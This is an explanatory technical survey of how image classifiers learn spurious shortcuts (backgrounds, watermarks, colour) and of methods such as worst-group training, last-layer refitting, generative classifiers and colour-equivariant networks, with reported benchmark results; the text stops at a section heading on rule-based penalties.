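Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by placing birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95% of the training pictures of each kind of bird have the matching background. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on pictures with the same mix, but 0% on pictures of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

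To correct this, a person names the background as the shortcut and labels each training picture with one of four groups, such as "waterbird on land". Training then minimises the average loss of the group where the classifier does worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $g$ runs over the groups and $N_g$ is the number of pictures in group $g$. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. They make up about 1% of the average in best-fit training, but here they can determine the whole loss. The finished classifier needs only the picture, not its group.

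This rule can fail in a large network, because such a network can fit every training picture, including the 56 exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, which leaves the rule little to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also kept the network from fitting perfectly, either by making weight decay ten thousand times stronger than usual or by stopping training early. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-50:

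| Settings | Average, best-fit | Average, worst-group training | Worst group, best-fit | Worst group, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Worst-group training with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points over ordinary best-fit training and lowered average accuracy by 4. Limiting how closely the network could fit its training pictures made best-fit training much worse. When a network can't fit all the pictures, best-fit training leaves the rare ones misclassified, since they barely affect the average. With strong weight decay, it classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, compared with 97.5% for worst-group training. Weight decay alone therefore does not remove this shortcut, contrary to what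 Truong and Truong's theory suggests.

The rare groups remain harder to learn from. Under strong weight decay, a model trained with the worst-group method scored 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_g}$ to each group's loss to give small groups priority during training.

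### Refitting only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a correction that takes less computation. They train the network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer gives each number a weight. They refit these weights on a set of pictures with equally large groups. The background now matches the bird in only half of the pictures, so the log-odds of a match fall from $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ to zero, and relying on the background no longer lowers the loss.

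*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reran these methods with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.1% for best-fit training, 86.3% for worst-group training and 92.2% for refitting the last layer. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the refit that uses no group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% and average accuracy from 84.1% to 92.2%. The second paper's averages are lower than those of Sagawa and colleagues, probably because its test gives more weight to the rare combinations.

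Refitting changes only how the last layer weighs numbers that the network already computes, so those numbers must contain enough information to tell the birds apart. Best-fit training had produced those numbers, but it had also led the last layer to give too much weight to the background.

This conclusion may hold only for pretrained networks. ImageNet contains many pictures of birds, so the network probably had useful bird features before it was trained on Waterbirds. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial shortcuts. Its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the whole network on pictures with randomised shortcuts raised this to about 71%, but retraining only the last layer raised it to 19%. The frozen layers had hardly learned to recognise the animals, so new weights in the last layer couldn't help much.

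### Cars with two shortcuts

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, an image collection for studying two shortcuts at once. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and another object on the right. The classifier has to separate "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and petrol stations, and country backgrounds include forest and desert roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows, horses and sheep.

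The background matches the car in 95% of the training pictures, and the object matches it in 95% too, independently of the background. Both match in 90.25%, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 4,000 training pictures for each class, so only ten per class have both an unusual background and an unusual object. The car fits in a square half as wide as the picture, and the object fits in one a quarter as wide, so the background covers more than two thirds of the area.

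The table shows accuracy in per cent, calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report. "Usual mix" weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Training | Labelled shortcut | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | None | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Worst-group | Background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Worst-group | Object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
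| Worst-group | Both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last layer refitted | Background | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Last layer refitted | Object | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| Last layer refitted | Both | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

Worst-group training with the background labelled raised accuracy by almost 10 points on pictures with an unusual background, but lowered it by 17 on pictures with an unusual object. When the researchers labelled the object instead, accuracy fell on pictures with an unusual background. The largest drop came from discarding training pictures until all the labelled groups were equally large. With only the object labelled, this reduced accuracy on unusual backgrounds from about 82% to 33%. Li and colleagues compare the pattern to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

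Labelling both shortcuts largely avoids the problem. The best method that uses both labels scored between 87% and 89% on every combination, but its accuracy on the usual mix was 89.0%, almost 9 points below best-fit training.

In Li and colleagues' test on UrbanCars, refitting the last layer did much worse than on Waterbirds, even with both shortcuts labelled. But in Alavi's rerun on UrbanCars, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. Much of the difference may come from the pictures used for refitting. Li and colleagues used a balanced part of the training set, which had only about 80 pictures because the two rarest groups had ten each. Alavi describes the method as using separate validation pictures, which in UrbanCars are balanced and new to the network.

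Some methods guess the exceptions instead of having a person label them. Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly, assumes the pictures it gets wrong contradict a shortcut, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. On UrbanCars, the result depended on when the first network stopped training. After one pass through the training set, the first network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes therefore mostly exposed the background shortcut, and the second network did better than best-fit training on unusual backgrounds but worse on unusual objects. After two passes, the first network's answers matched each shortcut about 71% of the time, and the second network had the opposite problem.

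### How the next shortcut takes over

A rule against the background removes the easiest way to lower the loss, but it doesn't direct training to the car. Most pictures still contain another object that predicts the label. If that object is easier to learn than the car's shape, best-fit training will use it next, because networks tend to learn easier features first.

The toy problem with two numbers per picture shows the effect if we add a third. Suppose the car has the value ±1, the background ±3 and the object ±2, and all three always match the class in training. In the widest-margin solution, each feature's part of the score is proportional to the square of its value. The car therefore supplies 1/14 of the score, the background 9/14 and the object 4/14. If a rule forces the background's weight to zero, the car supplies 1/5 and the object 4/5. The table shows the resulting scores, with a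 negative score meaning a wrong answer:

| Picture | No rule | Rule against background |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as usual | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unusual background | −0.29 | 1.00 |
| Unusual object | 0.43 | −0.60 |
| Both unusual | −0.86 | −0.60 |

The rule fixes the classifier's errors on pictures with an unusual background but causes errors on pictures with an unusual object. Before the rule, the classifier got the second kind right only because the background outweighed the misleading object. The object still counts four times as much as the car, and the background no longer offsets it.

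Alavi proves that this additive pattern holds for any number of shortcuts in a simplified linear model. Covering one more shortcut with a rule never makes the worst combination worse, though it can make other combinations worse. All combinations become safe once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts added together, so the rules don't always have to remove every shortcut. In the example, a rule against the background alone is not enough, because the object's 4 still exceeds the car's 1.

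Photographs of birds show the same pattern more weakly. Alavi pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched them 95% of the time and added a semi-transparent watermark that matched the class 90% of the time. Randomising the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background rule, 85.8% with the watermark rule and 98.2% with both. The drops were probably small because the pretrained network already recognised birds well.

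The drops in accuracy were much larger for the network trained from scratch on cats and dogs. When the pictures contained eight shortcuts, rules against four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The large number of shortcuts also made them harder to detect. Changing one shortcut in a picture rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still favoured the original answer. A test that looked for changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight. Engineers who edit a picture to look for shortcuts should therefore record the score as well as the answer.

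Gourabathina and colleagues prove that worst-group training sets no limit on the loss of an unlabelled group left out of its list. They also prove that either best-fit training already solves the worst-group problem for the incomplete list, or some solution to that problem gives at least one omitted group a higher loss than best-fit training does. This doesn't imply that every omitted group has a higher loss.

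*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing a known shortcut can also lead a classifier to rely on one that nobody has noticed, such as ruler marks beside skin lesions.

### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or a person to contact. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures.

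To measure the effect, the researchers placed a semi-transparent Chinese watermark on every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the networks they tested, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. Three versions of CLIP lost only 4 to 5 points overall, but still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. At least one of the huge web collections used to train such networks also contains cartons with watermarks, so training on more data had not removed the shortcut.

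The drop in overall accuracy probably has more than one cause. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so the model may have assigned many of the newly misclassified images to other classes, perhaps because the characters cover part of the object. The drop also varied with the kind of writing. In the supplement, the original watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.6 points, compared with 12.3 for a Korean watermark, 6.4 for an English one and 2.7 for a Japanese one.

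Li and colleagues report that rules against other shortcuts made networks rely more on the watermark. For example, after the last layer was trained on repainted pictures to reduce reliance on texture, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so that difference amounts to three pictures. The loss in overall accuracy grew by only half a point. These results are much weaker evidence than those on UrbanCars.

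A rule against the watermark itself worked well. When the researchers added random watermarks to training pictures, the overall loss fell from 25.4 to 5.8 points, and reliance on texture and background hardly changed.

### Correcting several shortcuts together

Different kinds of alterations may interfere with each other when a single network is trained on all of them. Repainting a photograph to hide its texture, for example, can make a watermark more conspicuous. Li and colleagues therefore give the network several last layers, each trained on one kind of picture, such as those with a changed background. Another small classifier estimates which kind a new picture resembles and weights the layers' answers accordingly.

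On UrbanCars, this method scored 96.7% on the usual mix and 90.8% when both the background and the object were unusual, compared with 28.4% for best-fit training in the latter case. Somebody still has to know both shortcuts in advance, and the method needs masks to cut out the cars and objects. It also depends on training the layers below the last one. When the researchers froze those layers, accuracy with both features unusual was only 54.0%, so the last layer was not the only source of the problem.

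Alavi tries to automate the search for shortcuts. Language and image models compare the network's mistakes with its confident successes, identify possible shortcuts, and edit the pictures to test each one. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 93.5% when these models could choose from a prepared set of exact edits, but only 80.0% when an image generator made the edits, because many of them left the background unchanged.

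Faulty edits can also do harm. In one experiment, Alavi randomised the backgrounds but left the watermark shortcut in place, and swapped the bird for one of the other class in 5% of the training pictures without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The swaps made the bird a less reliable guide to the label, while the watermark remained as reliable as before.

### Classifying by modelling the whole picture

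Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, propose a method that doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut. An ordinary classifier learns how probable each class is for a given picture. A generative classifier learns how probable the picture is for a given class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y).$$

For images, they use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It learns to remove random noise from pictures when told their class. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to it and has the model estimate that noise, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". It repeats this with many noise patterns and chooses the class with the smaller average error:

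$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\, \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise.

On Waterbirds, gradient starvation can keep an ordinary classifier from learning much about the bird once it has learned the background. A generative classifier has to model the bird too, because the bird is part of the picture. Li, Kumar and Pathak checked this explanation on a collection of online comments and found that the common examples soon stopped influencing the ordinary classifier but kept influencing the generative one.

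The table shows their results on images. The harder test measures performance on the worst-performing group for Waterbirds and the CelebA faces, on slides from a new hospital for the tissue images, and on the worst-performing region in a later period for the satellite pictures.

| Collection | Usual test, best-fit | Usual test, generative | Harder test, best-fit | Harder test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
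| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite pictures | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier did better on all four harder tests, but the best-fit networks were unusually weak because the researchers trained every network from scratch. That makes the comparison fairer, but engineers normally start with a pretrained network. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with a refitted last layer reached 92.2% in Alavi's test, well above 79.4%. On CelebA, ordinary training with both hair colours weighted equally did almost as well, with a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, and scored higher on the usual test, at 94.1%.

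The diffusion model was also much larger than ResNet-50, with 395 million parameters compared with 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the gain, although even the largest was several times smaller than the diffusion model.

Training takes two to three days on one graphics processor, but classification requires a lot of computation. With 100 noise patterns, classifying one photograph would take 200 passes through the network for two classes and 100,000 for ImageNet's thousand classes. Li, Kumar and Pathak say the method currently needs too much computation to be practical. They also don't know how to combine it with some common ways of altering training pictures, such as blending two pictures into one.

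On the online comments, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. Li, Kumar and Pathak use a simple simulation to investigate when generative classifiers do worse. In the simulation, the core feature varies around +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the shortcut predicts the correct class 90% of the time. The generative classifier models each feature as a bell curve and gives more weight to features that vary little within a class.

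When the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.15, a typical core value adds about 89 to the score. The shortcut adds only 4.4, however large its values are, whereas in the widest-margin solution features with large values have the most influence. When the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6, it adds only about 5.6, so the shortcut often determines the classification when the two conflict. Given unlimited data, the generative classifier would then get about 37% of the exceptions wrong, compared with 16% for the best ordinary classifier, because a bell curve is a poor model of a shortcut with only two values. In the simulations, the generative classifier also did worse when there was little random detail for an ordinary classifier to memorise.

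Unlike UrbanCars, none of the five collections was built with two separate shortcuts, so the results don't show whether generative classifiers avoid the Whac-A-Mole problem. Generative classifiers would probably rely on colour in the red and green digits, as classifiers trained for best fit do.

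## Flowers and bird species: when ignoring colour is the wrong rule

A classifier loses nothing by ignoring a watermark, because a watermark is never part of what makes a box a carton. Colour is harder to judge because it was a shortcut in the red and green digits, but gardeners and birdwatchers use it to tell species apart. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of monkshood, whose purple-blue flowers distinguish it from the snapdragon. A rule that makes the classifier ignore colour removes that information along with any shortcut.

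### Two ways to make a classifier ignore colour

The more common way is to recolour the training pictures, as with the photographs of shirts and trousers. In the usual version, called colour jitter, a program randomly changes a picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue each time the picture is used in training. Hue is the position on the colour circle, where red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart.

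How much information this removes depends on the size of the shift. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) use a typical setting, which shifts the hue by at most 36 degrees (a tenth of the colour circle) in either direction. This can turn red into orange but not into green. They also turn about one picture in five grey, which removes hue completely.

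A more elaborate way to ignore colour than turning every picture grey is to build the rule into the network. Each filter has several copies, each tuned to a different hue, and the network passes on only the strongest response among them. If a red petal turns blue, a different copy gives the strongest response, but its value stays the same, as long as the copies cover that hue shift.

### Ripe and unripe tomatoes

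Suppose a farm has photographs of 60 ripe red tomatoes and 40 unripe green ones that differ only in hue. A classifier that uses hue can get all 100 right. A hue-invariant classifier has to give every tomato the same answer. If it answers "ripe" it makes 40 mistakes, and if it answers "unripe" it makes 60, so its error is at least 40%. A larger network or more photographs would not help. Even the better answer, "ripe", misclassifies every unripe tomato, so worst-group accuracy is zero.

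Recolouring over the whole colour circle has the same effect. Afterwards, 60% of the red pictures and 60% of the green ones are labelled "ripe". Giving every picture a 60% probability of being ripe then produces the lowest average cross-entropy, 0.67, which is hardly better than the 0.69 of a constant 50:50 guess.

Other features, such as size, can reduce the number of mistakes caused by discarding hue. Suppose 45 of the 50 large tomatoes are ripe but only 15 of the 50 small ones are. A hue-invariant classifier can then label the large ones ripe and the small ones unripe, making 5 + 15 = 20 mistakes. Without such a feature, by the same break-even reasoning as for the coloured digits, discarding hue would improve accuracy only if hue matched ripeness in fewer than 60% of future pictures.

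### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a lower bound that covers the tomatoes as a special case. They group together all the pictures that a rule forces to share an answer, and call each group an orbit. Here a tomato and all its recoloured versions form one orbit. The best single answer for an orbit is its most common label, and every picture with another label is an unavoidable mistake. For a finite set of pictures, the bound is

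$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{orbits } O}\; \min_{y} \sum_{\substack{x \in O \\ f(x) \neq y}} p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ and $f(x)$ is its true label. With one orbit of tomatoes the sum is 0.40. With separate orbits for large and small tomatoes it is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20.

The theory also covers equivariance, which is weaker than invariance because it lets a network's output change with the input, but only in a prescribed way. Wang and colleagues distinguish three relations between such a rule and the data. Invariance to hue is correct for a given picture and hue shift if the recoloured picture also occurs in the data and belongs to the same class, as with red and blue cars. It is incorrect if the recoloured picture occurs but belongs to another class, as with the tomatoes, and extrinsic if the recoloured picture never occurs, as with a blue tomato. One rule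 can be all three within the same collection, and only the incorrect cases add to the bound.

The effect of extrinsic cases is harder to predict. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that they may even help a network learn, but Wang and colleagues show that they can also do harm. In one test, a simulated robot had to push one object to the left and another to the right, on a surface whose two halves were different shades of grey. A network built to treat mirror images alike could distinguish left from right only by these shades, and it succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

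Wang and colleagues also tested the bound on printed digits, using a network whose answer stays the same when a picture is mirrored or rotated by 90 degrees. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the network should get half of these two digits wrong, which limits its overall accuracy to 90%. It reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. They suspect that it beat the limit because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on the 6s and from 96.1% to 76.2% on the 9s, but rose from 93.7% to 95.9% on the 8s, which don't look like another digit when rotated or mirrored.

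The bound assumes that future pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. It applies to the best possible network with the rule, so it doesn't show whether the rule helps a real network learn from limited examples. The three categories are still used, for instance in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025), which examines how reliable such networks' confidence is.

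### Tracking hue instead of discarding it

Lengyel and colleagues try to let a network apply what it learns from one colour to others without losing colour information. Their layers also contain hue-shifted copies of each filter, but pass on every copy's response instead of only the strongest.

For example, a reddish pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. A filter that responds only to red, and its two copies, which respond only to green and only to blue, give responses equal to those values. Shifting the pixel's hue by 120 degrees changes both the values and the responses to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the same three numbers in a different order. The strongest response remains 0.9, which makes it hue-invariant, while the order shows the pixel's colour. A network can therefore learn a petal's shape from red flowers and recognise it in blue ones, while still distinguishing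 the two colours.

The first test used handwritten digits in three colours, with a separate class for each of the 30 combinations of digit and colour. Some combinations were much rarer than others among the 1,514 training pictures. The hue-tracking network scored 91.4% on a balanced test set, and an ordinary network of about the same size scored 71.6%. A network that cannot distinguish the colours can score at most 33.3%, according to a bound from Wang and colleagues. The two colour-invariant networks scored 24.2% and 29.4%.

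In the second test, only the digit determined the class, but each digit had a typical hue. Lengyel and colleagues varied how widely the hues spread around that typical hue. The hue-tracking network did better than its colour-invariant version when the standard deviation was below about 48 degrees. With more spread, colour was little help in identifying the digit, and the colour-invariant version did better.

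They then trained networks on eight collections of photographs and tested them on the original pictures and on copies with shifted hues. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the collections: Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flowers), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The "shifted" columns give the average accuracy over hue shifts around the whole colour circle. The colour-invariant layer, called CIConv, comes from earlier work on changes in lighting.

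| Network | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Ordinary, recoloured training pictures | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Colour-invariant layer | 68.7 | 59.0 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 65.8 | 64.6 |
| Colour-invariant layer, recoloured | 75.1 | 75.7 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
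| Hue-tracking | 68.2 | 33.3 | 71.4 | 59.0 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| Hue-tracking, recoloured | 74.2 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 64.5 |

The ordinary network depended heavily on colour to recognise flowers, since its accuracy fell from 66.8% to 13.4% when the hues changed. Yet the rules against colour did not lower accuracy on the original flowers. Recolouring raised it by 2 points, and recolouring with the colour-invariant layer raised it by 8, slightly more than recolouring with hue-tracking. Lengyel and colleagues note that relying too much on colour can make it harder to recognise kinds of flower that come in several colours.

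The gain may also have little to do with ignoring colour, because more varied training pictures may help whether or not they make the network ignore hue. AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of each training picture, raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 75.5% on the original flowers. The network still got only 16.0% on the hue-shifted ones, so it had not learned to ignore hue. Combining AugMix with hue-tracking gave 78.1%, the best flower result in the comparison.

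Recolouring the training pictures lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 pictures by 2 points, and the hue-tracking network's by almost nothing. The colour-invariant layer lowered accuracy by 32 points. Most of that loss can't come from missing colour, because recolouring made the ordinary network nearly insensitive to hue with only a 2-point loss. The layer probably removes other useful detail from such small pictures.

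Hue-tracking can also lower accuracy. The extra copies of each filter take up capacity, so Lengyel and colleagues made the network narrower to keep its size the same, and its accuracy on ImageNet was almost 3 points lower than the ordinary network's. Using hue-tracking in only the first two of the network's four stages raised accuracy to 70.0%, just above the ordinary network's. In general, extending hue-tracking to later stages helped only on image collections where ordinary networks learned strongly colour-specific features.

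### Pretraining that discards colour

Training can also impose a rule against colour before anyone has chosen a task. In contrastive learning, a network trains on unlabelled pictures. It sees two randomly altered versions of each picture and learns to give them similar lists of numbers, while giving different pictures dissimilar lists. If the alterations include recolouring, the network learns to leave colour out of these lists. Much of the colour information may then be missing when someone later needs it to tell birds apart.

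Xiao and colleagues measured this kind of loss directly for rotation. They trained a simple classifier on a pretrained network's output to identify which of four orientations a picture was in, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 61.1% when the pretraining had not included random rotations and 43.3% when it had.

To fix this, they divide the end of the network into branches. One branch treats all altered versions of a picture as the same. Another counts two versions as a match only if they have had the same colour changes, so it must keep information about colour. Other branches do the same for rotation and texture. A classifier for a new task can then use whichever branches help.

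They pretrained a ResNet-50 on about 125,000 ImageNet pictures from 100 classes, froze it, and fitted simple classifiers to its output. The table shows accuracy in per cent on those 100 classes, on 1,010 species from the iNaturalist collection, and on Flowers-102 with ten training pictures per class:

| Branches used | ImageNet, 100 classes | Species | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant only | 78.5 | 38.5 | 77.6 |
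| Invariant and colour | 79.7 | 42.9 | 79.5 |
| Invariant and rotation | 81.5 | 41.4 | 80.0 |
| Invariant and texture | 80.3 | 43.0 | 80.5 |
| All four | 82.2 | 45.9 | 81.9 |

Adding the colour branch raised the score by 4.4 points on species and 1.2 points on ImageNet classes. But the texture branch helped just as much with species, and any additional branch gives the classifier more numbers to work with. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a standard network with several branches that were all invariant. It scored 43.4% on species, compared with 39.5% for a standard network with one branch and 45.9% for their own method. More than half of their method's gain over the single-branch network came from having more branches, and the rest came from the combined effect of keeping information about colour, rotation and texture.

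On 200 bird species, a version of the method that kept colour and rotation scored 39.6%, compared with 36.7% for standard pretraining with recolouring. Because this version also kept rotation, its gain can't be credited to colour alone either. All these comparisons used pretraining with recolouring, so they show the value of recovering the information but not how well a network would do if trained without recolouring.

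### When the average rises and some classes fall

Average accuracy can hide the harm a rule does to a few classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, study this with random cropping, which trains a network on small pieces of each picture. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with crops that kept as little as 8% of a picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. Cropping during the ImageNet training also did harm when they reused the network for iNaturalist, lowering accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%.

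Colour changes were tested only on networks that were already trained. The networks still recognised some classes however much the colours changed, but soon failed to recognise others. A recolouring that preserves the label in one class can therefore remove the evidence for it in another.

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images of the classes that cropping harmed, accuracy on those classes still fell. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues explain why in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024). A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car", so the network learns to label wheels as cars. Preventing this error on the class "wheel" requires changing how images of cars are cropped.

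The tomatoes show the same effect with colour. Suppose someone recolours 48 of the 60 ripe tomatoes green and leaves all the unripe ones unchanged. The training set then has 88 green tomatoes, 48 of them labelled "ripe". The best-fit answer for a green tomato is now "ripe", so the classifier labels every unripe tomato "ripe".

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the earlier work had overestimated the harm. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, although some of its classes are nearly identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and many pictures show several objects. With newer annotations that accept every plausible label, the number of classes losing more than 4 points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37, and the average drop on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. For barn spiders, accuracy was highest with the strongest cropping.

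Ambiguous labels explain only some of the confusions that increased most in the affected classes. About 53% were between similar but distinct things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and another 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on recoloured pictures and report that this often affected pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture, as we would expect from the tomato example.

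Their own repair weakens the cropping for the classes that gain the most false positives, like "car" in the example. Changing the cropping for 50 classes raised accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. The earlier repair, which left the worst-affected classes uncropped, lowered accuracy on them to 43.0%. Milder cropping for every class raised it to 59.1% but lowered average accuracy by 2 points, so the targeted repair recovered about half of the accuracy that the worst-affected classes had lost. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation with A Two-Player Game Approach* (2024) reports another method that narrows the gaps between classes, tested on five datasets.

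### Removing a feature that adds no information

Discarding hue is harmful for the tomatoes because nothing else in the picture shows how ripe they are. Khani and Liang (2020) prove in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that accuracy can fall even when the discarded feature adds no information.

Their smallest example predicts a number instead of a class. The correct answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, which $z_1$ and $z_2$ fully determine. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many weight vectors fit it exactly, and training picks the shortest, as in the toy problems with two features.

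Without $s$, the shortest solution is $2z_1$, which gives $z_2$ no weight because the only example contains no information about it. With $s$, the shortest solution is $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$, so including the spurious feature amounts to guessing that $z_2$ has weight $\alpha$. This guess is exactly right when $\alpha$ is 2, and removing $s$ makes the predictions worse whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4. If $\alpha$ is −2, the guess is badly wrong and removing $s$ helps.

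The general result concerns linear regression without noise, with fewer training examples than core features. Let $\theta$ be the true weights of the core features, $\beta$ the weights that produce the spurious feature from them, and $\hat w$ the weight that training gives to the spurious feature. Khani and Liang's two conditions are together equivalent to saying that removal increases the error exactly when

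$$\hat w^2\, \beta^\top M \beta \;<\; 2\,\hat w\, \beta^\top M \theta .$$

The matrix $M$ describes how the test examples vary in directions that the training examples didn't cover. In those directions, the spurious feature's relationship to the answer must have the same sign as in the training examples, and its influence must not be too large.

Because $M$ depends on the test examples, removing the spurious feature can help one group of people or pictures and harm another. Khani and Liang show this by adding a third core feature, for which a model that uses the spurious feature makes a guess with the wrong sign. Removal then hurts groups that vary mostly in the second core feature and helps groups that vary mostly in the third. Removal isn't guaranteed to be safe even if the data is balanced so that the spurious feature and the answer are unrelated, or if the two depend on different core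 features.

The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but Khani and Liang found similar effects in experiments with them. One task was to tell whether a celebrity in a CelebA photograph was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Across their experiments, removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy and affected some groups much more than others. In CelebA, removing hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings, much as a rule against backgrounds made the UrbanCars classifiers rely more on the other object. Khani and Liang avoided the loss of accuracy with a form of self-training that uses additional unlabelled examples. The resulting model ignored the spurious feature and was about as accurate on average as the one that used it.

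## Traffic scenes: logical rules over recognised parts

The rules so far concern colours, pixels and regions of a picture, but people more often describe what they see by its parts. For example, a stop sign is octagonal, and a driver should stop for a red light or a pedestrian. To use such a rule, a network must first recognise the octagon, the light or the pedestrian. Researchers call these intermediate answers concepts, and the hand-written rule links them to the final answer. Such rules can help a great deal when labelled pictures are scarce, but a network can satisfy a rule on every training picture and still get the concepts wrong.

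### Turning a rule into a penalty

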